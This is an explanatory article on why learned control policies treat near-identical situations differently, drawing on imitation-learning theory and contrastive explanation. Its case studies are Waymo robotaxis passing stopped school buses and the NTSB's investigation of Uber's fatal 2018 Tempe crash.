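# Explaining why a learned control policy treats similar cases differently

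## Learned control policies and the question of unequal treatment

A learned control policy is a program that has learned, from data or by trial and error, to turn what a vehicle, robot or video game agent senses into actions. Its rules are implicit in the numerical settings of a neural network, often many millions of them, rather than written out by a person. An engineer cannot tell from reading those numbers what a car will do at a junction.

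Unequal treatment becomes a practical problem when a policy acts well in one situation and badly in another that looks almost the same. In 2025 and 2026, for example, Waymo's driverless taxis waited for some stopped school buses and drove past others. Regulators and engineers then want to know why. Explaining the difference takes some care, because situations can be "almost the same" in several senses, and because something other than the policy can cause a difference in outcome.

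### How training produces a policy

A policy, usually written π, is a function from states or observations to actions. A deterministic policy always gives the same action for the same input. A stochastic policy gives a probability for each action, and the program draws one at random according to those probabilities.

Most policies come from imitation learning, reinforcement learning or a mixture of the two. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) describes the basic form of imitation learning. An expert supplies n demonstrations, each a list of H states and the action the expert took in each. The learner has to produce a policy from these lists alone, without querying the expert further. The most direct method is behaviour cloning, which adjusts the network until its action at each demonstrated state is close to the expert's.

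Reinforcement learning trains a policy without an expert. The policy acts, usually in a simulator, and its action at each step t receives a numerical reward rₜ. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, so that later rewards count for less.

The training objectives of behaviour cloning and reinforcement learning do not require a policy to treat like cases alike. Behaviour cloning penalises departures from the expert's actions in the demonstrated states but constrains the policy little elsewhere. Reinforcement learning trains a policy to increase its total reward, which can be high even if the policy handles a rare situation badly. Any consistency across similar situations is a by-product of the training data and how the network generalises from it.

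### What changes in a closed loop

A policy runs in a closed loop, in which each action changes what the policy observes next. If xₜ is the state at step t and uₜ = π(xₜ) is the action, the next state is xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ), and the policy acts again from there. A wrong action can therefore affect later steps, whereas a program that labels photographs can mislabel one picture without any effect on the next.

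Small errors can therefore compound. When a policy trained on an expert's demonstrations makes a slight mistake, the robot enters a state that the expert rarely visited. The policy has had less training there, so its next mistake is likely to be larger. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes the standard remedy, an algorithm called DAgger. After the policy runs, the expert provides the right action for the states it reached, and the policy is retrained with those answers added to the data.

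Simchowitz and colleagues proved that the error can grow exponentially even in systems where the effect of any disturbance dies away quickly by itself. Their theorem covers every learner that works from demonstrations alone and returns a smooth policy, either deterministic or with random noise that does not depend on the state. For such learners there are problems in which the error in operation exceeds the best achievable error on the expert's own states by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps H. The proof constructs a worst case with two possible worlds, each with its own expert, and gives the learner too little data to distinguish them. A policy that imitates the expert well in one world destabilises the other. Simchowitz and colleagues also found ways to avoid this growth, including demonstrations that cover a wide enough spread of states, and "action chunking",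 in which the policy commits to several actions at a time before observing the state again.

*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) reports an experiment on twelve simulated robot-arm tasks. It added a small error to a single action, about as large as the policy's own typical error, and tracked how far the disturbed run drifted from an undisturbed one. When the policy was free to correct itself at every step, both runs used the same random draws, so chance in the policy could not explain the gap. The gap clearly shrank in only 3 to 88 of the tested states per task, compared with hundreds where it did not. Correction often stopped the gap from growing but seldom closed it. When the remaining actions were replayed without correction, 69.7% of states in a lifting task counted as unstable over eight steps but only 21.1% over twenty-four, because the runs separated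 quickly and then levelled off.

Two runs can start from nearly the same state and end differently, one in success and the other in failure, even though the policy gave similar actions for similar inputs at each step. There may therefore be no single wrong decision that explains the failure.

### What makes two situations near-identical

A near-identical pair is two situations that an informed observer would expect the policy to treat alike. An asymmetric outcome is a difference in action or result between the two situations in such a pair. Both definitions depend on what the observer considers relevant to the task, which may not match similarity in pixels or physical state, though these are easier to measure.

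A learned policy can treat the same physical situation differently when only the camera's view changes. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, kept the starting positions, the trained policy and the random seeds fixed and changed only the view. A policy called X-VLA succeeded in 68.2% of 1,000 cases with the original view, but in 36.0% when the view was changed from the start by a quarter of the full magnitude. Averages can hide such effects. Another policy, HiMem-WAM, succeeded in 72.5% of cases with the original view and 72.6% when the view changed in the middle of the task, but 66 cases had turned from success to failure and 67 from failure to success.

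Almost equal physical states can lead to very different results. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy to make a simulated figure walk, then changed the starting angle of its torso by 0.0005 degrees. Both the policy and the simulator were deterministic. After 50 steps the runs had clearly diverged, and the total rewards differed widely. They measured this sensitivity with the maximal Lyapunov exponent λ, where a tiny gap between two states grows in proportion to e^(λt). With no control, λ was zero in every environment they tested. Under the trained policies it was positive in all the walking and running tasks, so the sensitivity came from the policy's control of the body and not from the body alone.

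The number of changed pixels is a poor guide to which situations belong together. A large change can be irrelevant to the task, and a policy may rightly ignore it. In *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated test of general-purpose robot policies, success stayed at 90–100% when the experimenters altered shadows and colour temperature and varied the light's intensity by a factor of 500. New table and background textures lowered success by less than 5%. Yet success often depended on the wrist camera staying close to its normal position. The reverse case, a small change that is relevant, matters more on the road. The stop arm on a distant school bus fills a handful of pixels, but a driver's legal duty depends on whether it is out.

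### Two ways of asking why

The computer scientist Tim Miller distinguished two kinds of contrastive question. An alternative question has the form "why P rather than Q?" and concerns one situation in which Q did not happen, as in "why did the car drive on rather than stop?" A congruent question has the form "why P here but Q there?" and concerns two situations that both happened, as in "why did the car drive past this bus but stop for that one?"

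In Miller's notation, a causal model M is a set of variables with equations that determine each one from the others, and a context u fixes the values that come from outside the model. The expression (M, u) ⊨ P means that P is true when M runs in context u. An alternative question is about one context, where (M, u) ⊨ P and Q is false. A congruent question about an unchanged policy is about one model in two contexts, where (M, u) ⊨ P and (M, u′) ⊨ Q. If engineers updated the software between the two events, the model differs as well.

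Miller also gave a formal definition of a good answer, but this part of his work is weaker. In *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations*, McAreavey and Liu (2023) showed that the definition inherits faults from an older one by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. In one example, either lightning or a dropped match is enough to start a forest fire, and the older definition yields no explanation of the fire. McAreavey and Liu repaired Miller's definition only for alternative questions, not for congruent ones, which they call "bi-factual".

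The philosopher Peter Lipton gives a less formal standard in *Making a Difference*. His difference condition requires a contrastive explanation to cite a cause that is present in one history and absent at the matching place in the other. Suppose Smith developed paresis, a late effect of untreated syphilis, and Jones did not. Smith's syphilis explains the contrast if Jones never had syphilis, but not if Jones had it too. In both cases, it is a cause of Smith's paresis.

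Lipton modelled this condition on John Stuart Mill's method of difference, the logic of the controlled experiment. Mill compared an instance in which an effect occurs with one in which it does not. If the two instances differ in only one circumstance, and that circumstance is present only where the effect occurs, it is the cause or an indispensable part of it. Mill's method is used to find an unknown cause of an effect, while Lipton's condition tests whether a known cause explains a contrast.

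People who complain of unequal treatment are asking the congruent question, and a correct answer to the alternative question can leave it unanswered. Suppose a car passed a school bus because its software gave too little weight to flashing lights. That may well explain why the car drove on rather than stopped, but not why the same car, with the same software, stopped for another bus whose lights were also flashing. Lipton's condition particularly suits the congruent question because, by his own account, it works smoothly only where there are two actual instances to compare.

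Lipton acknowledged one large open problem: real situations seldom differ in a single cause, and several differences may push the same way or against each other. Two drives past two buses differ in light, traffic, speed and much else. Lipton observed that the ideal experiment would compare an instance with itself, changed in one respect, but that nobody can do this for events in the world. An engineer can come close with a policy stored on a computer by running the same recorded input again with one thing altered.

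### Where an asymmetry can come from

An asymmetric outcome has six possible sources, and more than one can be at work in the same pair.

- The situations may differ in something relevant that the observer overlooked. One bus had its stop arm out, say, and the other had already folded it in.
- The policy may depend on a spurious cue, an input feature that predicted the right action in training but gives no reason for it. In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026), a test of four policies on a suture-following task, random changes to the background cut one policy's success from 50% to 10% and another's from 65% to 10%. Errors in depth rose to 70% for the policy that had started at 50%, and the experimenters suspect that it had learned to judge depth from the background. They inferred this from the pattern of errors, which is weaker evidence than a test of the cue by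 itself.
- The sensors may have missed a relevant difference. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes a robot that had to place headphones on a stand while it watched from camera positions absent from its training. Even with an improved training method it succeeded in 14 of 30 attempts, against 30 of 30 for a laptop lid, a larger object whose movement is more constrained. The headphones need fine alignment, and from a new angle the image leaves their depth ambiguous.
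- The policy may choose at random by design. Stochastic policies can give different actions for the same input, and the explanation of the contrast is then a random draw.
- The closed loop may have amplified a difference too small for anyone to care about, as with the walking figure's torso.
- The cause may lie outside the policy, in a worn brake, a remote operator's instruction or another driver's swerve.

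An engineer who can rerun both situations with the same random draws can quickly tell whether chance caused the different treatment. It is harder to rule out a difference between the situations that the sensors missed, because the recordings do not contain it.

### Why some asymmetry is unavoidable

Even a perfect policy would treat some very similar situations differently. Consider­ed over a connected range of inputs (one without gaps), a policy that chooses from a fixed list of separate actions, such as "brake" and "continue", must switch somewhere unless it gives the same action everywhere. Very similar inputs on either side of the switch then get different actions.

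To prove this, suppose the car brakes for an obstacle 0 metres away and continues for one 60 metres away. The action at the midpoint, 30 metres, must differ from the action at one of the ends, so at least one half of the range has different actions at its two ends. That half can be halved in the same way. After 20 halvings, two distances less than a tenth of a millimetre apart get different actions. The halving can continue indefinitely, closing in on a switching point, so inputs arbitrarily close to that point get different actions. In a real car, sensor readings come in small steps, so the search ends with two neighbouring readings that get different actions.

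Engineers can move a switching point but cannot remove it. Adding a third action, such as slowing down in doubtful cases, replaces one switching point with at least two. A policy that randomises can let the probability of braking rise gradually with closeness, but it will sometimes act differently on identical inputs. Continuous actions avoid the jump where a compromise makes sense, as it often does in steering. A compromise does not make sense when a car must stop for a school bus, because a car that only slows down still passes the bus.

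In *Buridan's Principle*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport (1984) reached a related result that is easily confused with this one: no discrete decision "based upon an input having a continuous range of values" can be certain to finish within a bounded length of time. The name comes from the donkey that starves between two bales of hay. If the bales are at positions 0 and 1, and Aₜ(x) is the position at time t of a donkey that starts at x, then Aₜ(0) = 0 and Aₜ(1) = 1, because a donkey that starts at a bale stays there. Lamport assumed that the donkey's position at any later time depends continuously on its starting point, as is usual in physics. Then for every t, however large, there is a range of starting points from which the donkey is still between the bales. By the same reasoning, a driver who must either cross railroad tracks or wait will end up in front of the train for some range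 of arrival times.

According to Lamport's principle, a physical mechanism with a deadline will fail to decide in time for some inputs. The switching argument doesn't depend on time or physics. It assumes that every input gets an action, and concludes that some inputs that are close together get different ones. Lamport's problem is manageable for computers because, with good circuit design, the chance of an unfinished decision falls exponentially with the time allowed, but extra time doesn't remove a switching point.

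Treating similar cases differently therefore does not prove that a policy is faulty. That depends on where the policy switches between actions and which feature triggers the switch. A braking rule needs a cut-off, and nothing justifies placing it at one exact point rather than a tenth of a millimetre away, but a designer can place it where either action would be safe. A policy that switches actions based on the colour of a bus's roof cannot be justified in this way.

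A distinction between two situations is principled if the difference in treatment follows repeatably from a difference between the situations that justifies it, and arbitrary if it follows from chance or from a difference that does not justify it. Reruns can test whether the difference in treatment is repeatable, but judging whether it is justified requires a standard from outside the policy, such as traffic law.

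## Waymo's robotaxis and stopped school buses, 2025–2026

On 22 September 2025, a driverless taxi run by Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Alphabet, came out of a side street in Atlanta and met a school bus that was letting students off. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then turned briefly right to clear the front corner of the bus, swung left across the front of the bus, close to the students, and drove away along the left side of the bus.

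The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, described this manoeuvre in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened an investigation on 17 October. At the time, NHTSA had one incident on file, which it had learned of from the news, but it thought earlier ones were likely because of what Waymo had told it and because the cars were covering about two million miles a week. The investigation, PE25013, was a preliminary evaluation, an early step towards deciding whether a product has a safety defect. It covered Waymo's fifth-generation automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that drive the car without a human driver. Learned policies can make up part or all of an ADS.

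The car stopped first, which narrows the search for a cause. A car that passes a bus at full speed may never have detected it, but one that stops and then leaves has responded to something. An explanation therefore has to cover both what made the car leave early and why, in other encounters, a Waymo waited until the bus folded in its stop arm.

### The count in Austin

Most of the evidence came from Texas. The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) told Waymo in a letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), that the company's cars had illegally passed its buses nineteen times since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 times a week. In one recording, a car drove past a stopped bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars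 off the streets from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo refused, as Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

Austin's number was high partly because the district's school buses carry enforcement cameras, whereas reports from Atlanta depended on someone happening to see a violation. Phil Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about thirty years, pointed out this difference in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. A Reuters story carried by Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), put Atlanta's total at six. The Los Angeles school district told Education Week (2026) that it had no documented incidents, although Waymo operates there too. The apparent difference in the cars' behavior between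 Austin and Los Angeles might therefore be due to a difference in cameras.

The district's figure also counts only the buses that Waymo's cars passed, not the ones they waited for, so it cannot show what share of encounters the 1.5 violations a week represented. Koopman estimated that the cars broke this law perhaps ten times as often as human drivers, but called the calculation "back-of-the-envelope". Waymo maintained that its cars did better than people.

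### The cause Waymo reported

On 24 November Tanya Topka, director of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, emailed Waymo (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025) to ask whether the company had stopped driving during the hours the district named, whether it had a software fix, and whether it would file a recall. Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on 2 December, and the company filed it on 10 December as number 25E084.

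In the United States, a recall begins with a written report in which the manufacturer describes the defect, the products that have it, how it was discovered and the remedy. A software recall can be done without taking the vehicles to a garage. Waymo owned all 3,067 affected systems and finished updating them on 17 November, three weeks before NHTSA received the report. Such reports are useful for explaining the cars' behaviour because they require the company to give a specific, public account of what went wrong. NHTSA's publication of that account does not mean the agency has found it to be correct.

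Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the behaviour to two pieces of software working together. The older piece was meant to keep the car out of the way of "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. If the automated driving system calculated that the car might be blocking one, it could move the car on.

The newer piece arrived with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September. The release changed how the ADS predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the ADS sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. The older feature then worked as designed, and the car drove off while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

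Waymo gave no worked example, so this one is hypothetical. A car stopped near the front of a bus would count as an obstacle if the software predicted that the bus was about to pull away, but not if it predicted that the bus would stay where it was.

Waymo dated the first known event of this kind to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued before the bus had retracted its stop arm. The Atlanta incident happened on the same day, but Waymo named no city and said the car slowed, whereas NHTSA said it stopped, so it is unclear whether these are the same event.

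### Comparing software releases

Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while analysing a rise in the rate at which the cars passed buses with the stop arm extended. The report does not describe how they singled out the prediction change, but its argument for blaming the release has the form of Mill's method of difference. The cars already had the priority-vehicle feature, but the behaviour appeared only with the August release, so something in that release must have contributed to it. The table sets out the comparison, based entirely on Waymo's account.

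| Software | Could avoiding a blockage override waiting for a school bus? | Method of prediction | Did cars drive off for this reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release of 20 August 2025 | Yes | Old | No |
| From that release until the fix | Yes | New | Sometimes |
| From the release of 5 November 2025 | No | New, with no reversal reported | No |

Neither piece was enough alone. The first row has the feature without the new predictions, and the third has the new predictions without the feature's power to override. Waymo's fix addressed the second column. The ADS no longer ranks getting out of another vehicle's way above staying stationary for a bus with its signals on. The software may therefore still sometimes calculate that a waiting car is in the way, but that calculation should no longer make the car move.

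In Miller's notation, comparing releases holds the context u roughly steady and changes the model M. This method suits driving software because a company keeps every version and knows which one each car ran on a given day. The school-bus case also shows weaknesses in the method.

A software release usually bundles many changes, so when violations rise after a release, engineers still have to find which change caused it. The convincing way to do this is to replay recordings of the same encounters through the old software, the new software, and the new software with one change undone. Waymo may have done this, but its report mentions a "successful validation" of the fix without giving details.

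Timing could also explain a rise in violations. The new software spread through the fleet in mid-September, a few weeks after schools reopened and buses returned to the roads. More buses mean more violations even if the software stays the same. An increase in violations per bus encountered would therefore be much better evidence that the software was responsible than an increase in the total. Waymo did refer to "increased rates" but did not publish them.

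In the report, Waymo linked twelve traffic citations to the defect, the earliest from 25 September and the latest from 14 November, three days before the last cars received the fix. These dates fit the explanation closely, but they support it less than they seem to, because Waymo chose which citations to count as related to the defect. A citation from early September would have been left off the list because the explanation didn't cover it.

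Some violations do seem to have fallen outside it. The rate increased, so it was presumably already above zero. Fox 7 Austin, in *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, reported that the district's videos ran from the first week of classes in August, before the release was in wide use. Besides the correction, the November software contained "other enhancements" to behaviour around school buses, which suggests that the engineers had found more to improve.

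Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, and the company relies on such totals to argue that they are safe. Koopman concluded that if a new software release had introduced the behaviour, the miles driven by earlier versions did not predict how the new version would treat a school bus.

Comparing releases can explain why cars with the August software drove off when cars with the older software had not. It does not explain why two cars with the same August software treated two buses differently, which is what a parent in Austin would ask. The report explains this only in part. The car that left had calculated that it was in the way, and the car that stayed presumably had not. This meets Lipton's difference condition but leaves unexplained why the calculations differed. Something in the first scene, perhaps the angle of the bus or a second bus behind it, must have changed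 the prediction, but Waymo wrote only that the behaviour occurred "in certain circumstances". Without knowing those circumstances, nobody can judge whether the distinction was principled.

### What the regulator asked for

NHTSA asked Waymo for much more information than the recall report contains. On 3 December, a week before Waymo filed the report, the agency sent the company twelve numbered demands, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). Answers were due by 20 January 2026, with penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each failure to comply. Waymo's answers are not public, but the demands show how a defect investigation looks for a cause.

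For every incident, NHTSA asked for the exact version of the ADS, specific enough to tell one update from the next, and the time at which the car requested help from a remote worker. It also asked for every relevant design change since March 2020, with the reason for each and the versions before and after. These answers would let the agency compare releases. NHTSA also asked whether the system's approach to school buses varied by location, and how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Austin's count lacks this last figure, which is needed to calculate a rate.

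Waymo had to supply video of each possible violation, starting at least 30 seconds before it and ending at least 30 seconds after, with a synchronised rendering of the ADS's planned path and the movements it predicted for other road users. It also had to briefly explain the decision-making that led to the violation. If the video could not explain the behaviour, Waymo had to add views of whatever else in perception or planning had influenced it. If the recall report is right, the renderings for each incident caused by the defect should show a wrong prediction about the bus or another priority vehicle shortly before the car moves.

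NHTSA asked for recordings of the incidents but not of comparable encounters in which the car waited properly, though a request for all of Waymo's tests and simulations might have brought some in. That choice is reasonable for an agency whose job is to find defects, but it leaves a large gap for anyone asking why the car treated similar cases differently. Investigators could use the file to explain why the car went rather than stayed in each incident and still have no comparable case in which it waited.

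### A remote worker's answer

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and makes recommendations, but it cannot order a recall. It opened investigation HWY26FH007 into the Austin incidents, and on 3 March 2026 it published preliminary facts about one of them in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, in clear weather and daylight, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. It was in the right-hand westbound lane, with red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way on the undivided road was the first vehicle to stop. Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

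The waiting car sent a prompt to a remote assistance worker in Novi, Michigan, asking, "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another passenger vehicle went by before the worker answered "No". The Waymo then set off and passed the bus with the stop arms still extended, and the vehicle behind followed it. Six vehicles passed the bus, including five that were not Waymo's, and there was no crash.

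The NTSB's facts suggest that the car stopped waiting because a remote worker gave it a wrong answer. In the defect described in the recall report, no remote worker is involved, and the car leaves because it calculates that it is blocking a priority vehicle. The car also should have had the corrected software by then, since Waymo had finished installing it eight weeks earlier. A bystander would have seen the same behavior in either case, with the car stopping for a bus, waiting, and leaving too early.

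The cause therefore lay only partly outside the policy. The ADS sent a prompt to a remote worker even though the bus in front of it had flashing lights and two extended stop arms. After the worker answered "No", it drove past the bus while those signals were still on display. The car would have stayed where it was if its designers had let its own view of a stop arm outweigh the worker's answer. The NTSB has not published what the worker could see, how long the worker had to reply, or why the ADS sent the prompt. It is also not known whether the passing traffic affected the worker or the ADS. Four vehicles had driven past the bus by the time the answer came, which might have suggested to someone watching a screen in another state that the signals were off.

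Education Week also reported that some security videos show human drivers passing the stopped buses alongside automated cars, and Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers do this before it decided on the recall. Such comparisons help assess how dangerous the cars are relative to human drivers, but they do not help explain why a Waymo waits for one bus and passes another, since Waymo's software was not controlling the other cars.

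When the NTSB published its facts, it labelled them preliminary and subject to change, and said all aspects of the incident remained under investigation. Two days later, the trade magazine School Bus Fleet ran the incorrect headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). Koopman expected a final report to take 12 to 24 months from the opening of the case. In November 2026 the NTSB was still investigating and had issued no final report, so there is no official finding of probable cause for any of the school-bus incidents.

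### Incidents after the fix

By the time of the January incident, people in Austin already doubted that the recall had solved the problem. The district complained in its November letter that five of its nineteen violations came after Waymo wrote on 5 November to assure it that software updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence against the fix, because the cars involved may still have been running the old software. Waymo began installing the update on 5 November and finished on the 17th.

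Later incidents are harder to dismiss. In December, The Washington Times (2025) reported that school officials had cited at least three violations after the update was complete. Two more followed on 12 and 14 January, the second involving a bus on a special-needs route. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that the NTSB then added to its investigation a 25 March incident in which a Waymo passed a bus while children were boarding.

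On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, to assess whether Waymo's software fix was adequate and to find out what caused the incidents that followed it. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and NHTSA closed its earlier evaluation, PE25013, in favour of it. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified in that evaluation happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo said it had updated the last car. Bot Mutiny noted in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) that NHTSA marked the total number of incidents as confidential, and that opening a query is not a finding that the fix failed.

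Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements to vehicle behavior around school buses" and had received no citations since March.

NHTSA's statement and Waymo's reply can both be true, because most of the incidents could have come after the fix even if they had become less frequent. Suppose the cars illegally passed 12 buses in the nine weeks before the fix and 24 in the 36 weeks after it. Two thirds of the incidents would then have come after the fix, although the weekly rate had halved. Without the total, which was withheld, or a published count of how many buses the cars met in each period, nobody outside NHTSA and Waymo can tell whether the fix reduced the rate, left it unchanged or coincided with an increase.

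Waymo's figure has a similar weakness, because a citation requires somebody to record the car and the police to act on the recording. Waymo discovered the 22 September event, the first it traced to the defect, through its own monitoring, and the event led to no citation. Seven months without citations, some of them in the summer holidays, are encouraging but do not show that the cars passed no stopped buses.

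What NHTSA's statement does rule out is that the fix put an end to the incidents.

### One cause and many incidents

The recall report can be correct about the defect it describes and still explain only some of the incidents. Removing a cause that engineers found in a few cases should reduce the number of incidents, but it will eliminate them only if that cause was present in all of them. A shared outcome is poor evidence of a shared cause. In the January incident, for example, the preliminary facts suggest that a different cause produced the same result.

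Even before the fix, some violations may have had causes other than the defect. Waymo linked twelve citations to the defect, but Austin alone had counted nineteen violations by 20 November, so at least seven of Austin's violations are not among those citations. Some of the seven may have had the same cause without leading to a citation, while others may have had a different cause. Neither Waymo nor NHTSA has published a list that matches each incident with a cause.

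The later incidents have several possible explanations. The correction may have missed some situations in which a car calculates that it is in the way. The ADS may have a second fault, older than the August release, that the more prominent first one had hidden. Remote workers may have given wrong answers on other mornings too. Koopman suggested that the difficulty may be broader, because school buses are fairly rare and have their own rules, and a stop sign that swings out from a bus means something different from one on a post. Koopman would expect a system learned end to end, from sensor data to driving, to handle such cases badly, but raised this for the industry to discuss and did not claim that it was the root cause.

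Waymo recalled its driverless cars in November 2026 because they had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, as Rivers reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). This resembles the school bus failures, but the resemblance reveals little about the cause. Both failures might come from a common weakness in how the ADS decides that a wait is over, or they might look alike only because every premature departure looks the same from outside.

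Investigators have to examine each incident separately to distinguish between these possibilities. The software version shows whether a car had the fix. The log shows whether the ADS calculated that it was blocking a priority vehicle, and the remote assistance record shows whether a person told it to go. NHTSA asked for most of this material in December 2025. If a car had the new software, did not calculate that it was blocking a priority vehicle and received no instruction to go, none of the explanations offered publicly so far would account for the incident.

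## Uber's fatal crash in Tempe: what a full crash investigation establishes

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental automated driving system struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across several lanes where there was no crosswalk. The system had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier and tracked her until the impact, but never braked hard. The operator in the driver's seat, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show.

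The NTSB investigated the crash for twenty months. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a timed log of how the software classified the object ahead and where it predicted that object would go. The public file on Waymo's school-bus incidents has no such log.

### Collecting the records

The NTSB sent specialists in roads, vehicles, company operations, human performance and onboard recorders. A separate group examined the driving system, and its work appears in the *Vehicle Automation Report*.

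Investigators seldom know a company's software well enough to decode its logs alone, so the NTSB gives organisations with relevant knowledge a formal role in gathering facts. Under this arrangement, which it calls the party system, the NTSB alone analyses the facts and draws conclusions. In Tempe the parties were Volvo, Uber's Advanced Technologies Group and the Arizona Department of Transportation. Companies have less reason to withhold material because the NTSB does not assign blame and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

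Uber supplied the evidence about its own software, which raises a concern about its reliability, but the investigators could check some of it. The Volvo's factory-fitted modules had kept 8 to 15 seconds of data, and the car's movements in that data matched Uber's log. The operator said she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. Operators used the tablet to note unusual events, but it had logged no input from her at that time. A camera in the car showed her looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. Uber's log was the only source for the software's classifications.

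Police and NTSB investigators returned to the road four nights later, at the same hour. An officer in dark clothing stood with a bicycle on the woman's likely path while another officer slowly drove the same SUV towards that spot. The driver could see the officer with the bicycle from 637 feet away. In the dashboard video, the woman appears only about two seconds before impact, so anyone who relied on the video would have blamed the darkness.

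### Second by second

Uber's system classified each detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from the goal it assigned to that class and the object's earlier positions, called its tracking history. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane normally got the goal of continuing along the lane. An object classified as "other" got no goal, and the system treated it as stationary.

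Whenever the system reclassified an object, it discarded the tracking history and predicted the path as if the object had just appeared. The table summarizes the NTSB's timeline.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle (new) | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle (kept) | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
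| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Stationary after each change, otherwise along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle (new) | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle (kept) | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other (new) | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle (new) | In the SUV's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle (kept) | In the SUV's lane |

At 1.5 seconds the system planned to steer around the object to the right. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible.

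The system never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have assigned her the goal of crossing the road, because Uber had not designed it to expect people to cross outside crosswalks. It could still have predicted a crossing from her measured speed and direction, but only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian.

### Similar moments, different predictions

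Successive entries in this log can describe nearly identical situations. Between 2.6 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the SUV's speed and the object's class stayed the same, and a person on foot moves only about half a foot in a tenth of a second. Yet at 2.6 seconds the system predicted that the bicycle would stay where it was, and at 2.5 seconds that it would travel along the next lane. The system had no tracking history at 2.6 seconds because the class had just changed, but it had some by 2.5 seconds.

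The entries at 4.2 and 3.9 seconds show the same contrast for the class "vehicle", and the contrast recurred during the alternation that followed. This explanation answers a congruent question, and it meets Lipton's difference condition because the history was present in one case and absent in the other. The NTSB did not need to infer the rule from the pattern, because it knew how Uber had designed the system.

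The distinction was repeatable but arbitrary, because a new label for an object is no reason to ignore where it has been.

Keeping the tracking history might not have been enough to save the woman. Even when the system had some history, it predicted that she would move along the lane, when she was actually walking across it, because it assigned that goal to anything it classified as a vehicle or bicycle. Uber later revised the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions when the object's class changed, and could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing anywhere.

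The NTSB traced the error forwards from the changing labels to the wrong prediction, but it did not trace the labels back to the sensor data to explain why they kept changing. On that question, it observed only that identifying objects is a challenge for any automated driving system. Its explanation is therefore excellent for the part of the software that followed rules, but it does not cover the part that recognised objects.

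### The second without braking

The system predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that required the car to slow at more than 7 m/s² (0.71 g), or to increase its braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the system suppressed braking for one second. During that second, it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator could take over. Uber added the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

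Once that second had passed, the system would brake as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gradually, which it did 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was traveling at 39 mph.

This rule also made the system treat another pair of similar cases very differently. The system braked immediately if a hazard required braking just below the threshold, but did not brake for one second if the hazard was slightly more urgent. Any policy that chooses between separate actions has to switch somewhere, but this one wrongly switched from braking to waiting as the urgency increased.

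A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that removing the delay alone would have made little difference. If the system had begun to brake 1.2 seconds before the crash and increased its braking at no more than 5 m/s³, the SUV would still have been travelling at 30 to 35 mph when it reached the woman. Uber later removed the delay and raised that limit to 20 m/s³. Together, the two changes would have cut the impact speed to the low 20s mph.

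### Another driver, another design

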